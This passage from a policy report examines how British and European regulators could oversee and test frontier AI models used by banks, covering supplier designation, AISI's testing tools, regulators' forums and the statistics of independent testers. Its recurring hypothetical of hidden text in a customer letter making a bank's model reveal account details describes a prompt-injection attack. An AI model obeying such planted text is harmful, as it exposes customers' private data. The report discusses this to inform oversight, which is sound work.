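A supervisor's powers apply mainly to the firms it licenses. Anthropic holds no banking licence, so the PRA could not demand access to Mythos the way it can demand a bank's records.

Supervisors would have needed to question the banks even with access to the model, because much of the risk depends on the bank. If Mythos can turn a newly discovered flaw into a working attack in a day, a bank that repairs its payment system in two days is exposed for one day, and a bank that takes 30 days is exposed for 29. A supervisor can learn how long a bank takes by asking for its repair records, which AISI cannot do.

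However, this method covers only the flaws a bank knows about. A bank can honestly report that it repairs serious flaws within two days while others remain undetected. Mythos caused alarm because it found flaws that had gone unnoticed in common software for years. A supervisor that relies on the bank's records won't learn about such flaws until someone has searched for them with a capable model.

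Supervisors could learn more from existing tests of banks' defences, without testing the model on its own. Under Britain's CBEST scheme, which the Bank of England started in 2014, specialist companies imitate real attackers against a bank's live systems. EU law requires selected financial firms to undergo similar tests at least every three years. If the testers used a model like Mythos, the supervisor would learn whether that bank's defences held, which AISI's simulated networks could not show. The testers would need the developer's permission to use such a model, or would have to use an open-weight model some months behind it.

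### Three routes to a technology supplier

Financial law also gives supervisors some reach over companies that sell technology to banks.

| Route | How it reaches a supplier | What supervisors can do | Specialist AI developers designated by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK critical third parties regime | The Treasury designates the supplier | Require scenario tests, incident reports and self-assessments, and order expert reviews | None |
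| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | The European supervisory authorities designate the supplier | Request information, investigate, inspect and recommend changes | None |
| US Bank Service Company Act | A bank contracts out a service that the law covers | Examine the work as if the bank did it itself | The law has no designation process |

On 13 July, regulators began to oversee the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, the first suppliers covered by the British regime. The Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 on 17 November (Wraight 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). In January, the Treasury Committee had asked the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*).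 By early December, the Treasury had designated cloud providers but not Anthropic or OpenAI. Google and Microsoft also develop models, but regulators oversee only the specific services that the financial system relies on, not all of the two companies' AI work.

Under DORA, one of the three European authorities for banking, insurance and markets becomes the lead overseer of each designated supplier. It works through a joint examination team, with staff from the three authorities and from national supervisors whose firms use the supplier, so each country doesn't have to send its own inspectors to a company such as Amazon. The law requires team members to know about information technology and operational risk, but they may not know how to test a language model.

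The overseer can charge a supplier a daily penalty for withholding information or obstructing an inspection. Its recommendations do not bind the supplier, which may refuse them and explain why. If the risk remains, national supervisors can, as a last resort, order banks to stop using the service. This power gives the recommendations some force, but using it could hurt a bank more than the supplier if the bank has no replacement ready.

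The three authorities designated 19 suppliers in November 2025, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was among them. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that officials at a conference in Paris on 2 December thought specialist AI developers were likely to meet the criteria in future. Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, indicated that AI companies had expressed interest in joining. The officials gave no timetable.

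The American law dates from 1962, when banks were beginning to send their bookkeeping to outside computer centres. It lets federal bank regulators examine contracted-out work as if the bank had done it on its own premises. Regulators do not have to designate the supplier first, so the law is quicker to use than its European counterparts. But it covers banking services such as bookkeeping and statistical work, and whether it also covers renting a general-purpose model may depend on what the bank does with the model.

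Credit unions, which are member-owned lenders, fall outside this arrangement. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in May 2025 that the National Credit Union Administration lacked the authority to examine technology suppliers, and again urged Congress to consider granting it. The regulator had briefly held that authority until it expired in 2001. If a bank and a credit union bought the same chatbot, the bank's regulator might be able to examine the company that made it, while the credit union's regulator would have to rely on the credit union's paperwork or the company's voluntary cooperation.

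### Could these powers be used to test a model?

If the Treasury designated Anthropic as a critical third party, regulators could ask how banks would manage without Claude for a fortnight. They could also require Anthropic to rehearse such an outage, report incidents and explain how it would restore the service. An outage of that length is realistic, because Fable 5 was unavailable for more than two weeks in June.

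Supervisors would have a weaker case for asking whether Claude could break into a bank. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) says the oversight covers only the resilience of the services a supplier provides to UK financial firms. An expert review could perhaps examine a model's behaviour where a fault in it might interrupt those services, but a general test of its hacking ability would be hard to justify on that basis.

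DORA gives inspectors somewhat broader powers. They can examine the systems and data that contribute to a supplier's service to financial firms, and the overseer assesses how the supplier tests its technology. If European banks depended on Claude, a joint examination team could reasonably ask for Anthropic's cyber test results. But the law does not expressly let the team run its own attack simulations on the model, and a supplier could argue that a model's ability to harm third parties is irrelevant to the reliability of its service. The American law has a similar limit because examiners inspect a supplier as they would a bank, and bank examiners mostly review evidence that others produce.

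All three routes also rest on the assumption that the danger comes from depending on a supplier. In April the danger was that an attacker might use Mythos, or a similar model, against banks that had never bought anything from Anthropic. Designating Anthropic would have given the Bank of England a formal relationship with the company, which might have improved the flow of information, but the British banks' problem was that Anthropic was not yet supplying them.

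Financial supervisors may also lack the staff for such tests. Bobby Dean, a member of the Treasury Committee, asked on 14 July whether the Bank had the knowledge to hold technology suppliers to account. Nathanaël Benjamin, the Bank's executive director for financial stability strategy and risk, replied that the PRA had "entire divisions" of specialists in operational resilience. Those specialists are well suited to judging whether a cloud company can restore its service, but drawing out a model's full hacking ability takes different expertise.

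### From banks' defences to the whole system

In July, supervisors shifted their focus from individual banks to the whole financial system. The European Systemic Risk Board and the Bank of England both published warnings about frontier AI early that month. *Banking Regulators Warn That AI Could Threaten Financial System* (PYMNTS, 2026) summarises them. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee considered three scenarios that depended on how fast firms fixed flaws, how the technology developed, and how soon attackers obtained the strongest models.

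The committee found a risk even without attackers, because every repair to a bank's software can break something and AI may greatly increase the number of repairs. If one repair in 200 caused an outage, a bank that made 200 repairs a month would expect one outage a month. If better models revealed five times as many flaws and the bank took no more care over each repair, it would expect five. Banks had been told in the May statement to repair flaws faster while managing the operational risks of doing so. By July the Bank regarded those risks as a possible threat to the financial system in their own right.

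The Bank therefore planned cyber stress tests that give more weight to attacks that hit several firms at once or spread through shared suppliers. It was also considering whether some firms should be able to rebuild their systems from scratch on isolated machines, or use a stand-in facility that keeps a minimum service running. These measures would help against any severe attack, whether or not it involved AI, so they would be worthwhile even if the Bank predicted the next model incorrectly.

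International work was slower. In June the Financial Stability Board proposed 12 sound practices for the use of AI in finance, one of them on cyber risk. In August Bailey, the board's chair, wrote to the G20 that frontier AI's effect on cyber risk was the most pressing near-term threat, according to Insurance Business' *Bank of England chief warns AI cyber risk threatens financial stability*. He also wrote that many jurisdictions had no protocols for managing the development, release and deployment of advanced models (The National, 2026). The board can recommend such protocols, but each country has to create its own.

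By the autumn supervisors had better evidence of how much firms relied on outside AI. The title of Wraight (2026), *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, gives the main result of a survey by the Bank and the FCA. In November the Bank, the PRA and the FCA opened a consultation on how to recover the cost of overseeing critical suppliers, which runs until 19 January 2027 (*Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers*, Financial News, 2026). The outcome may affect how many specialists the regulators can afford if AI developers join the list of critical suppliers.

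### A fast response to an unusually visible risk

The British arrangement worked reasonably well for cyber risk. AISI published results within six days of the announcement, and supervisors were talking to banks at about the same time. Supervisors could act before anyone had tested Mythos against a real bank because most of the remedies were the same whatever a test would have shown. How much good they did is harder to judge, because they keep each bank's repair records confidential and outsiders cannot tell whether British banks fixed flaws faster in the autumn than in the spring.

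Several things made this risk easier to deal with than most. Anthropic warned of the risk itself and gave AISI early access, which another developer might not have done. AISI had spent three years building cyber tests, and the results of a simulated attack are easy to understand because it has a clear end point. The banks also wanted to protect themselves, since they would lose money and customers if an attack succeeded.

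Suppose a new model drafts slightly worse replies to bereaved customers, and ten banks adopt it for complaints over a year. The developer has nothing to announce, because its tests never covered bereavement. Customers who give up on a valid claim save the bank money, so the bank has less reason to look for the fault. The existing complaints rules define a good outcome, but a supervisor can't use them to identify which model to worry about. Nobody would call the heads of the banks to an urgent meeting, because nothing would seem to have happened on any single day.

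Advice from chatbots could go wrong in the same way. The News International's *UK regulator may bring ChatGPT, Claude under its rules* (2026) reports that Mills recommended the FCA examine whether general-purpose chatbots need to come under financial regulation, since people increasingly ask them about money. If a chatbot steers many 30-year-olds towards pensions with high charges, most will not feel the loss until they retire. Regulating its developer would give the FCA the power to ask for records, but someone would still have to work out what bad advice looks like across thousands of different conversations.

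Supervisors also work on some risks that have not had a dramatic launch. In April the Bank was already planning tests of herding, in which AI trading systems react to stress in the same way and make a market fall worse. It has long experience of modelling markets and can study herding without Anthropic's help. But its tests will be only as realistic as its assumptions about how the trading systems behave, and it needs evidence for those assumptions from the firms that use the systems and the developers that supply the models.

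## Sharing staff, tools and findings, and proposals to move the capacity

AISI's findings on Claude Mythos could reach the Bank of England through published results, a meeting and a webinar. A central body can also lend a regulator staff, give it software, test a model alongside it or run tests at the regulator's request. Laws or contracts restrict most of these channels.

| Channel | What reaches the regulator | What gets lost | Main legal obstacle |
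|---|---|---|---|
| Published results | Scores and an outline of the method | Sensitive details, and often the link to the regulator's own sector | Few, once the developer has agreed to publication |
| Confidential briefing | A specific weakness and the model's name | Often the proof | The developer's confidentiality terms |
| Secondment | An experienced tester's judgement | Much of it, when the person leaves | Duties of secrecy to both employers |
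| Shared software | A working test procedure | Secret test questions and early access to models | Data protection law, if the tests use real case files |
| Joint test | A result, and practice in producing one | A separate second opinion | Access agreements that cover only the central body's staff |
| Pooled expert service | An answer to the regulator's own question | Time spent in a queue | Limits on who may see the regulator's files |

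### Briefings, secondments and joint tests

Suppose AISI finds that a line of hidden text in a customer's letter makes a bank's model reveal account details. If AISI publishes the finding without naming the model, the FCA learns that such attacks work but not which banks to call. AISI could name the model in a confidential briefing. But developers usually set confidentiality terms when they share an unreleased model, so AISI may need the developer's consent first.

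The FCA would also have trouble using the briefing against a bank, because a bank that faces a penalty can normally see the evidence, and AISI may be unable to release it. The FCA would do better to treat the briefing as a tip and tell the bank to try the same kind of attack on its own system. The result would show whether the bank's software blocks the attack, and the FCA could use it as evidence. Someone at the FCA would still have to understand the tip well enough to write the instruction.

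The law places tighter limits on information going from regulators to AISI. Under section 348 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, the FCA may not pass on confidential information about a firm without consent unless an exception applies. The exceptions cover sharing that helps the FCA do its own job, so it could probably give AISI a bank's complaints records to analyse on its behalf. Its legal case for sharing them would be weaker if AISI only wanted them for research. The Communications Act 2003 has a similar rule for what Ofcom learns about individual businesses.

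Some knowledge is hard to put in a briefing. A tester who has read thousands of transcripts can often tell that a model failed because a tool broke, and the easiest way to pass on that judgement is to lend the tester. AISI could not lend one to every regulator, since one secondee for each of ten regulators would take nearly a tenth of its technical staff. Cavanaugh and Camilleri regard these staff as AISI's most critical asset and warn against overstretching them. Regulators could instead send their own staff to AISI, which would take up less of AISI's staff time, but the visitors would need security clearance and could not share everything they learned with their colleagues.

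A joint test spreads the same kind of knowledge, as the ECB's mixed teams did with bank models. In a joint test of the complaints system, AISI's staff could design the attacks while the FCA's staff judged which failures would hurt customers. American officials from other agencies can already take part in CAISI's evaluations. A British regulator could do so with an unreleased model only if AISI's agreement with the developer allowed it.

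### Inspect, AISI's free testing software

The AI Security Institute made its testing platform, Inspect, open source in the spring of 2024, according to its *Fourth progress report*. A test in Inspect has three main parts: a set of tasks, a procedure for giving them to the model, and a scorer that grades the replies.

For the complaints system, the tasks could be the bank's 1,000 old letters, each with the category staff chose. The procedure would use the bank's instructions, and the scorer would compare the model's categories with the staff's. When the supplier releases a new model, the tester changes the model's name and runs everything again. Inspect logs each run, so a colleague can check the scoring later.

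Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that several other national institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the United States, use Inspect. They think it could become the industry's standard tool, which would make it cheaper to start a testing firm and easier to find trained staff. A regulator can use Inspect without permission, but if its tests include real letters, it must comply with data protection law and would be wise to run the model on its own machines.

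Using Inspect does not give a regulator AISI's most sensitive questions, its early access to models or the staff who notice when a score looks wrong. Without these, a regulator could install the software and have a score within a week, but the score could be badly misleading.

The AI Security Institute has since released a second free tool, optstop, which it says continues a test where uncertainty is high and stops where the estimates are precise or stable enough. If a test has 20 tasks with 50 attempts at each, the full test takes 1,000 attempts. If 12 of the tasks give a clear answer after ten attempts, the tester needs only 520 (12 × 10 + 8 × 50). That saving would help a regulator with little money, but the regulator has to set the stopping rule carefully, because a fault that appears in one attempt out of 100 has about a 90% chance of not appearing in the first ten.

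### The British regulators' forum

The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) shares knowledge of rules and markets more than skill in testing. The Competition and Markets Authority, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) and Ofcom founded it in 2020, and the FCA joined the following year. The DRCF calls itself a voluntary forum. It has a small core team and relies on its members' staff for much of the work.

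One of the forum's larger experiments was the AI and Digital Hub, a pilot service that gave innovators free, informal advice from several regulators at once. For example, a company whose chatbot discussed savings and stored customers' data could get one answer that covered both financial and privacy law. The forum's October 2025 report on the pilot concluded that such a service can offer significant value to both innovators and regulators, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2025).

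The DRCF's *Annual Reports* list papers, events and a new series of innovation hubs as the main outputs for 2025/26. These include a paper on the future of agentic AI but no test of a model. In July 2026 the members published what they had learned from using generative AI in their own work, which SCL's *DRCF shares insights about innovating with generative AI* (2026) summarises. The forum is also starting a Research Lab in 2026/27, but the DRCF (2026) describes its purpose as coordinating the members' research agendas.

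The forum can still help regulators take a common position early. On 16 November the four members wrote jointly to ministers about personal AI agents, which carry out tasks such as shopping on a user's behalf. In the letter, which the DRCF (2026) published, the regulators set out what they expect of firms that bring these products to market. A company that builds such an agent therefore has less room to exploit differences between the regulators' views.

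The forum's membership is narrow. It does not include the Prudential Regulation Authority or the medicines regulator, so a finding about a model that banks and hospitals both use would have to reach them another way. Members also remain bound by their own secrecy laws. Some of the cooperation comes from proximity. Ofcom's Andrew Breeze told a parliamentary hearing that Ofcom was lucky to share an office with the ICO.

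### France's pooled experts

France's *Pôle d'expertise de la régulation numérique* (PEReN), or centre of expertise for digital regulation, is closer to a shared technical service. It dates from 2020 and works for ministries and independent regulators. Its data scientists and programmers can audit algorithms, analyse data and write code, according to PEReN's *Rapport d'activité 2023*. Like AISI, PEReN cannot fine anyone, and a regulator that uses its work keeps the power to act on it.

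The Ministère de la Culture put PEReN's team at about 20 experts, and ActuIA (2022) reported a roadmap of about 60 projects for 2022. That allows at most four months of one person's time per project, which can be enough to audit how an online shop ranks its products, but AISI's cyber programme takes far more. PEReN's director, Nicolas Deffieux, described its resources as modest for its missions.

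French lawmakers also had to give the team a legal basis for some of its work. A 2021 law deals with its collection of data from online services, and a French government decree (2025) specifies how it may collect data automatically for its experiments. A British pooled service would probably need similar legislation to do more than analyse the files that regulators are free to give it.

PEReN's position inside government is awkward because it answers to the ministers for the economy, communication and digital affairs, while some of the regulators it serves are independent of ministers. A regulator investigating a company that the government hopes to attract to France may hesitate to share the file with PEReN.

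PEReN's work now extends to AI models. The *Rapport annuel 2025* (2026) of CNIL, the French data protection regulator, lists PANAME, a partnership to audit the confidentiality of AI models. Models can memorise personal details from their training data and later reveal them. CNIL needs software that can detect such leaks, and PEReN is one of the partners building it. PEReN also belongs to INESIA, the national AI evaluation institute that France formed in 2025, so the experts who help regulators have colleagues who test general-purpose models.

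### What British regulators asked for and got

Before ChatGPT was released, the British government's Office for AI commissioned the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, to find out whether regulators wanted to pool capacity. In *Common regulatory capacity for AI*, Aitken, Leslie and colleagues (2022) used "common capacity" to mean ways for regulators to coordinate, share knowledge and pool resources. They proposed a hub at a politically independent institution with expertise in AI, a description that fits the Turing Institute itself well. The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin summarised the study as finding most regulators badly unprepared.

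The government kept responsibility for coordination instead. In February 2024 it announced the £10 million to "prepare and upskill" regulators and asked the main ones to publish plans for AI by the end of April, according to the UK government's *UK signals step change for regulators to strengthen AI leadership*. Ten regulators sharing the fund equally would each have received a one-off £1 million, while AISI gets more than six times the whole fund every year.

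In the spring of 2024, MPs on the Commons science committee thought the sum too small. They pointed out that years of austerity had already left regulators short of money for their existing duties, as Gilbert + Tobin recounts. The committee also wanted the government to develop central coordination much further, with joint investigations, a simpler way to refer cases between regulators and more information sharing. Its chair, Greg Clark, told Computer Weekly that regulators were under-resourced compared with "the finance that major developers can command".

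The next grants had a different purpose. In September 2025 the DRCF (2025) received £800,000 from a government AI Capability Fund for a digital library to help innovators find and follow the rules. The government also announced £2.7 million for regulators' AI capability, which it presented as a way to streamline regulation and bring products to market faster (UK government, *Investment in British AI companies hits record levels*). According to Greenberg's *UK Offers £2.7M to Regulators for AI Training and Adoption*, the recipients include the energy, aviation and nuclear regulators, which would run pilots using AI themselves.

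It is unclear how much of this money came from the original £10 million. Using AI to read applications faster may help a regulator do its job better, and its staff may learn something about AI's mistakes, but this does not test whether a bank's model follows hidden instructions.

By 2026 the regulators' resources differed widely. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2026), the transcript of a February hearing, records Breeze's view that Ofcom had the resources to keep up with AI, though with difficulty. Mary-Ann Stephenson, who chairs the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), said the commission's budget had stayed at £17.1 million since 2012 while its duties had grown. She put the cut at 35% over ten years and urged the government to fund existing regulators properly, including for joint work.

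The ICO's William Malcolm mentioned new powers to require technical reports and compel witnesses. These will help the ICO get evidence from companies, but it will need people who can judge the quality of the reports. Computer Weekly's article on the same hearing also identified capacity and resources, not a lack of legal powers, as the main constraint.

Seven months later the committee concluded that money alone would not be enough. Its final report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), found that many regulators deal with some harms from AI but no single body coordinates those regulators, although ministers had promised a central function in 2023. The committee called for an AI bill and a new regulator.

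### A regulator that can compel access

In the July 2026 report that MLex summarises, the Ada Lovelace Institute called for a dedicated regulator, which would go furthest in combining technical expertise with enforcement power. If the regulator found the weakness to hidden text, it could require the developer to fix the model for every bank, hospital and insurer that used it.

The Ada Lovelace Institute had argued for part of this before. Its *New rules?* (2024) drew lessons from three other regulatory regimes and concluded that AI needs independent institutions with enough money and a basis in law. The institute wanted to build on what Britain already had, including the AI Safety Institute.

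The main objection to compulsory powers is that Britain could lose access to foreign models, as the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, warned in December. Events in the autumn weakened this objection. Cavanaugh and Camilleri recount a Politico report from September that the White House had asked AI companies to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI regained access after 17 days. Britain had no compulsory regime, so staying voluntary did not protect it. But a British law would hardly have persuaded an American company to defy the White House. Compulsory powers would help most when a company is reluctant to give access and its own government doesn't mind either way.

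Hersey (2026) reports in *How AI sovereignty has eclipsed safety as UK government's prime concern* that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in March that AISI needed no further statutory powers and that the government could regulate quickly if things went wrong. Britain's experience with online safety suggests that regulation would be slow. The government published its plans in 2019, Parliament passed the Online Safety Act in 2023, and the first main duties on platforms took effect in 2025.

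The government may have started to hedge. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reports that the government tabled a clause in October that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere and test their platforms. The clause would not require every model to pass a test before release, a rule the government still opposes.

The science of evaluation is also young, so a regulator could end up enforcing a poor test. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* accepts that a new regulator for the most advanced AI may eventually be necessary, but describes a debate about whether to create one soon or give ministers interim powers first. *From Turing to Tomorrow* proposes a flexible, principles-based regulator, which could change its tests without new legislation. That seems better than delay, although developers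 would be less certain of what they had to do.

Supporters of "an AI regulator" also want different bodies. The human rights committee wants one that protects people from discrimination and loss of privacy, while the campaign group ControlAI wants to turn AISI itself into an independent regulator of the most advanced models. ControlAI's plan would save the time needed to build a second team of testers. It would also change AISI's conversations with developers, because an engineer who now explains an odd result to an AISI researcher would be explaining it to someone who could fine the company.

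### Stronger teams in the existing regulators

The case for this proposal starts with sector knowledge. At the February hearing, Stephenson said the tax authority had used technology to look for people who claimed child benefit after leaving the country. In 63% of the cases, they had not left permanently. Some may have returned to Northern Ireland by road through the Republic, so the data would not have shown their return. Testing a general-purpose model would not have found that mistake, but someone who knew how families in Northern Ireland travel might have.

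Existing regulators also already have legal powers, so a team that finds a fault can quickly consult its own lawyers. Breeze thought Ofcom had a good grasp of AI in its sectors and would want any coordinating body to delegate to it. In the House of Lords, Lord Harper, a former Conservative minister, opposed a single AI regulator and preferred that existing regulators apply common principles (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

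Small regulators are the least able to support their own evaluation teams. If a specialist costs £100,000 a year with overheads, a team of five would take about 3% of the EHRC's budget, and the commission says it is already short of money for its other duties. The team would have no early access to models and would barely function if two members left in the same month.

The reply is that a small team can avoid the hardest work. Many application tests, like the hypothetical Irish experiment with pairs of CVs, need a competent analyst, a good question and a few thousand test cases. The EHRC could run a similar test on a British hiring tool. The reply fails for cyber attacks and biological weapons, where five people could not reproduce AISI's work. It only partly holds for attacks with hidden text, because attackers keep inventing new ones. In these areas, a regulator's team would mostly have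 to understand other people's findings and ask the right follow-up questions.

### A shared service that tests but does not punish

A shared service would test models and applications at regulators' request and leave enforcement to them. The earlier cost comparison favours this arrangement, and small regulators would benefit most. A developer might also be more open with testers who have no power to fine it, although it would know that their report could go to a regulator that could fine it.

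PEReN shows that regulators with different duties can use the same experts. A British version could sit inside AISI or beside it. Putting it inside AISI would bring better access to models, but complaints handling would need the same staff as work on cyber weapons, which would probably take priority. A separate service could reserve staff time for ordinary consumer harms, but it would have to recruit in the same market as AISI.

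A service without powers may produce findings that nobody acts on. A busy regulator could file the report on hidden text and do nothing for a year. Parliament could require regulators to reply in writing to each serious finding within, say, 60 days, and to explain any decision not to act. The reply would not have to make the attack public. This would not force a good decision, but it would give Parliament a record to examine if customers later lost money.

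Private firms could do some of the evaluations in the queue. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI help set requirements for testing firms and that the UK Accreditation Service certify the firms that meet them. Their proposal is mainly meant for government buyers and critical infrastructure, but a regulator could also hire the certified firms. AISI would need a wider mandate, and the regulator would have to choose and pay the tester rather than leave that to the company being tested.

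### Capture, pay and speed

A regulator is captured when it starts to serve the industry it oversees. This can happen without bribery, because its staff may hope for industry jobs or depend on companies for information. Tarran (2024), in *£10m for UK regulators to ‘jumpstart’ AI capabilities*, noted warnings about capture in the same week that ministers announced the fund.

The movement of people is the most visible risk. In September 2026 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan about Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister. Clifford had taken what Onwurah called a global lobbying role at Anthropic and intended to remain chair of ARIA, a public body that funds research, much of it on AI. In the letter, which the committee published as *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Onwurah called this a clear conflict of interest and asked what safeguards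 the government had put in place. ARIA does not test models for AISI, and Onwurah does not allege interference with any test. But the case does show that governments and AI companies recruit from the same small group of people.

AISI's dependence on developers for access may matter more in daily work. It needs their goodwill to see their next models, so it has a reason to be gentle about the current ones. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes it as treading a delicate path as calls for regulation grow. There is some evidence that AISI has kept its independence. In September it published an unfavourable result about OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra despite relying on OpenAI for early access, but outsiders cannot know what it decided not to publish.

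Each proposal changes these pressures. A power to compel access would make a tester less dependent on developers' goodwill, but staff could still leave for jobs at AI companies. Teams inside sector regulators would be further from AI developers but closer to banks or broadcasters, and ministers also expect their regulators to support growth. Harper wanted the AI principles balanced against those duties. A ban on joining a developer for a year after leaving would reduce one risk in all three cases, but it would make the posts harder to fill.

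Pay is a reason to concentrate the rarest skills. AISI can make up for lower salaries with early access to new models, but a hospital regulator has no such access to offer. It can offer clinicians and data analysts interesting work on patient safety, so it may hire well enough for application tests but struggle to recruit people who can break a model's safeguards.

No single arrangement is consistently the fastest. A regulator's own team can look into a complaint the next morning, while a shared service may put it in a queue behind others. The central body is usually faster when a new model is released, because it may already have had the model for weeks. A new regulator would take the longest to set up, but it could then act fastest against a developer because it could use its own powers without having to persuade another body to act.

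### How much a second and third tester add

The value of a second opinion depends on how independent the testers are. If three testers each miss a certain fault 30% of the time and their mistakes are independent, all three will miss it 2.7% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3).

However, the testers may share a blind spot, for example because they all use the same test questions, set the same token limit or receive the same version of the model from the developer. Let s be the probability that the fault lies in this blind spot, where all three testers miss it. If the fault lies elsewhere, each tester misses it independently with probability q. Each tester's overall miss rate stays at 30% if s + (1 − s)q = 0.3. The probability that all three miss the fault is then s + (1 − s)q³.

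| Chance that the fault lies in the shared blind spot (s) | Each tester's miss rate outside it (q) | Chance that all three miss it |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 2.7% |
| 10% | 22.2% | 11.0% |
| 20% | 12.5% | 20.2% |
| 30% | 0% | 30% |

Even a 10% shared blind spot makes it about four times as likely that all three testers will miss the fault. With a 20% blind spot, adding the second and third testers reduces the chance of missing it only from 30% to 20.2%. A fourth tester who works in the same way would lower it to about 20.0%, which would hardly justify hiring one.

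The growing use of Inspect creates some risk of this kind, though probably not the largest, because many people can read its code and two teams can use it with entirely different tasks. Identical tasks and access are more worrying. If a developer gives every institute the same version of a model with the same safeguards left on, all of them may mistake the model's refusal for inability, and their matching reports will look like strong confirmation.

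More testers also mean more false alarms. If each independent tester wrongly reports a fault in 5% of sound models, three of them will produce at least one false report for about 14% of sound models, and someone has to investigate each report. A government that pays for a second opinion should therefore buy one that differs from the first. With the 20% blind spot, adding a fourth tester who also misses 30% of faults, but works from separate questions and access, would cut the chance that every tester misses a fault from 20.2% to about 6%.
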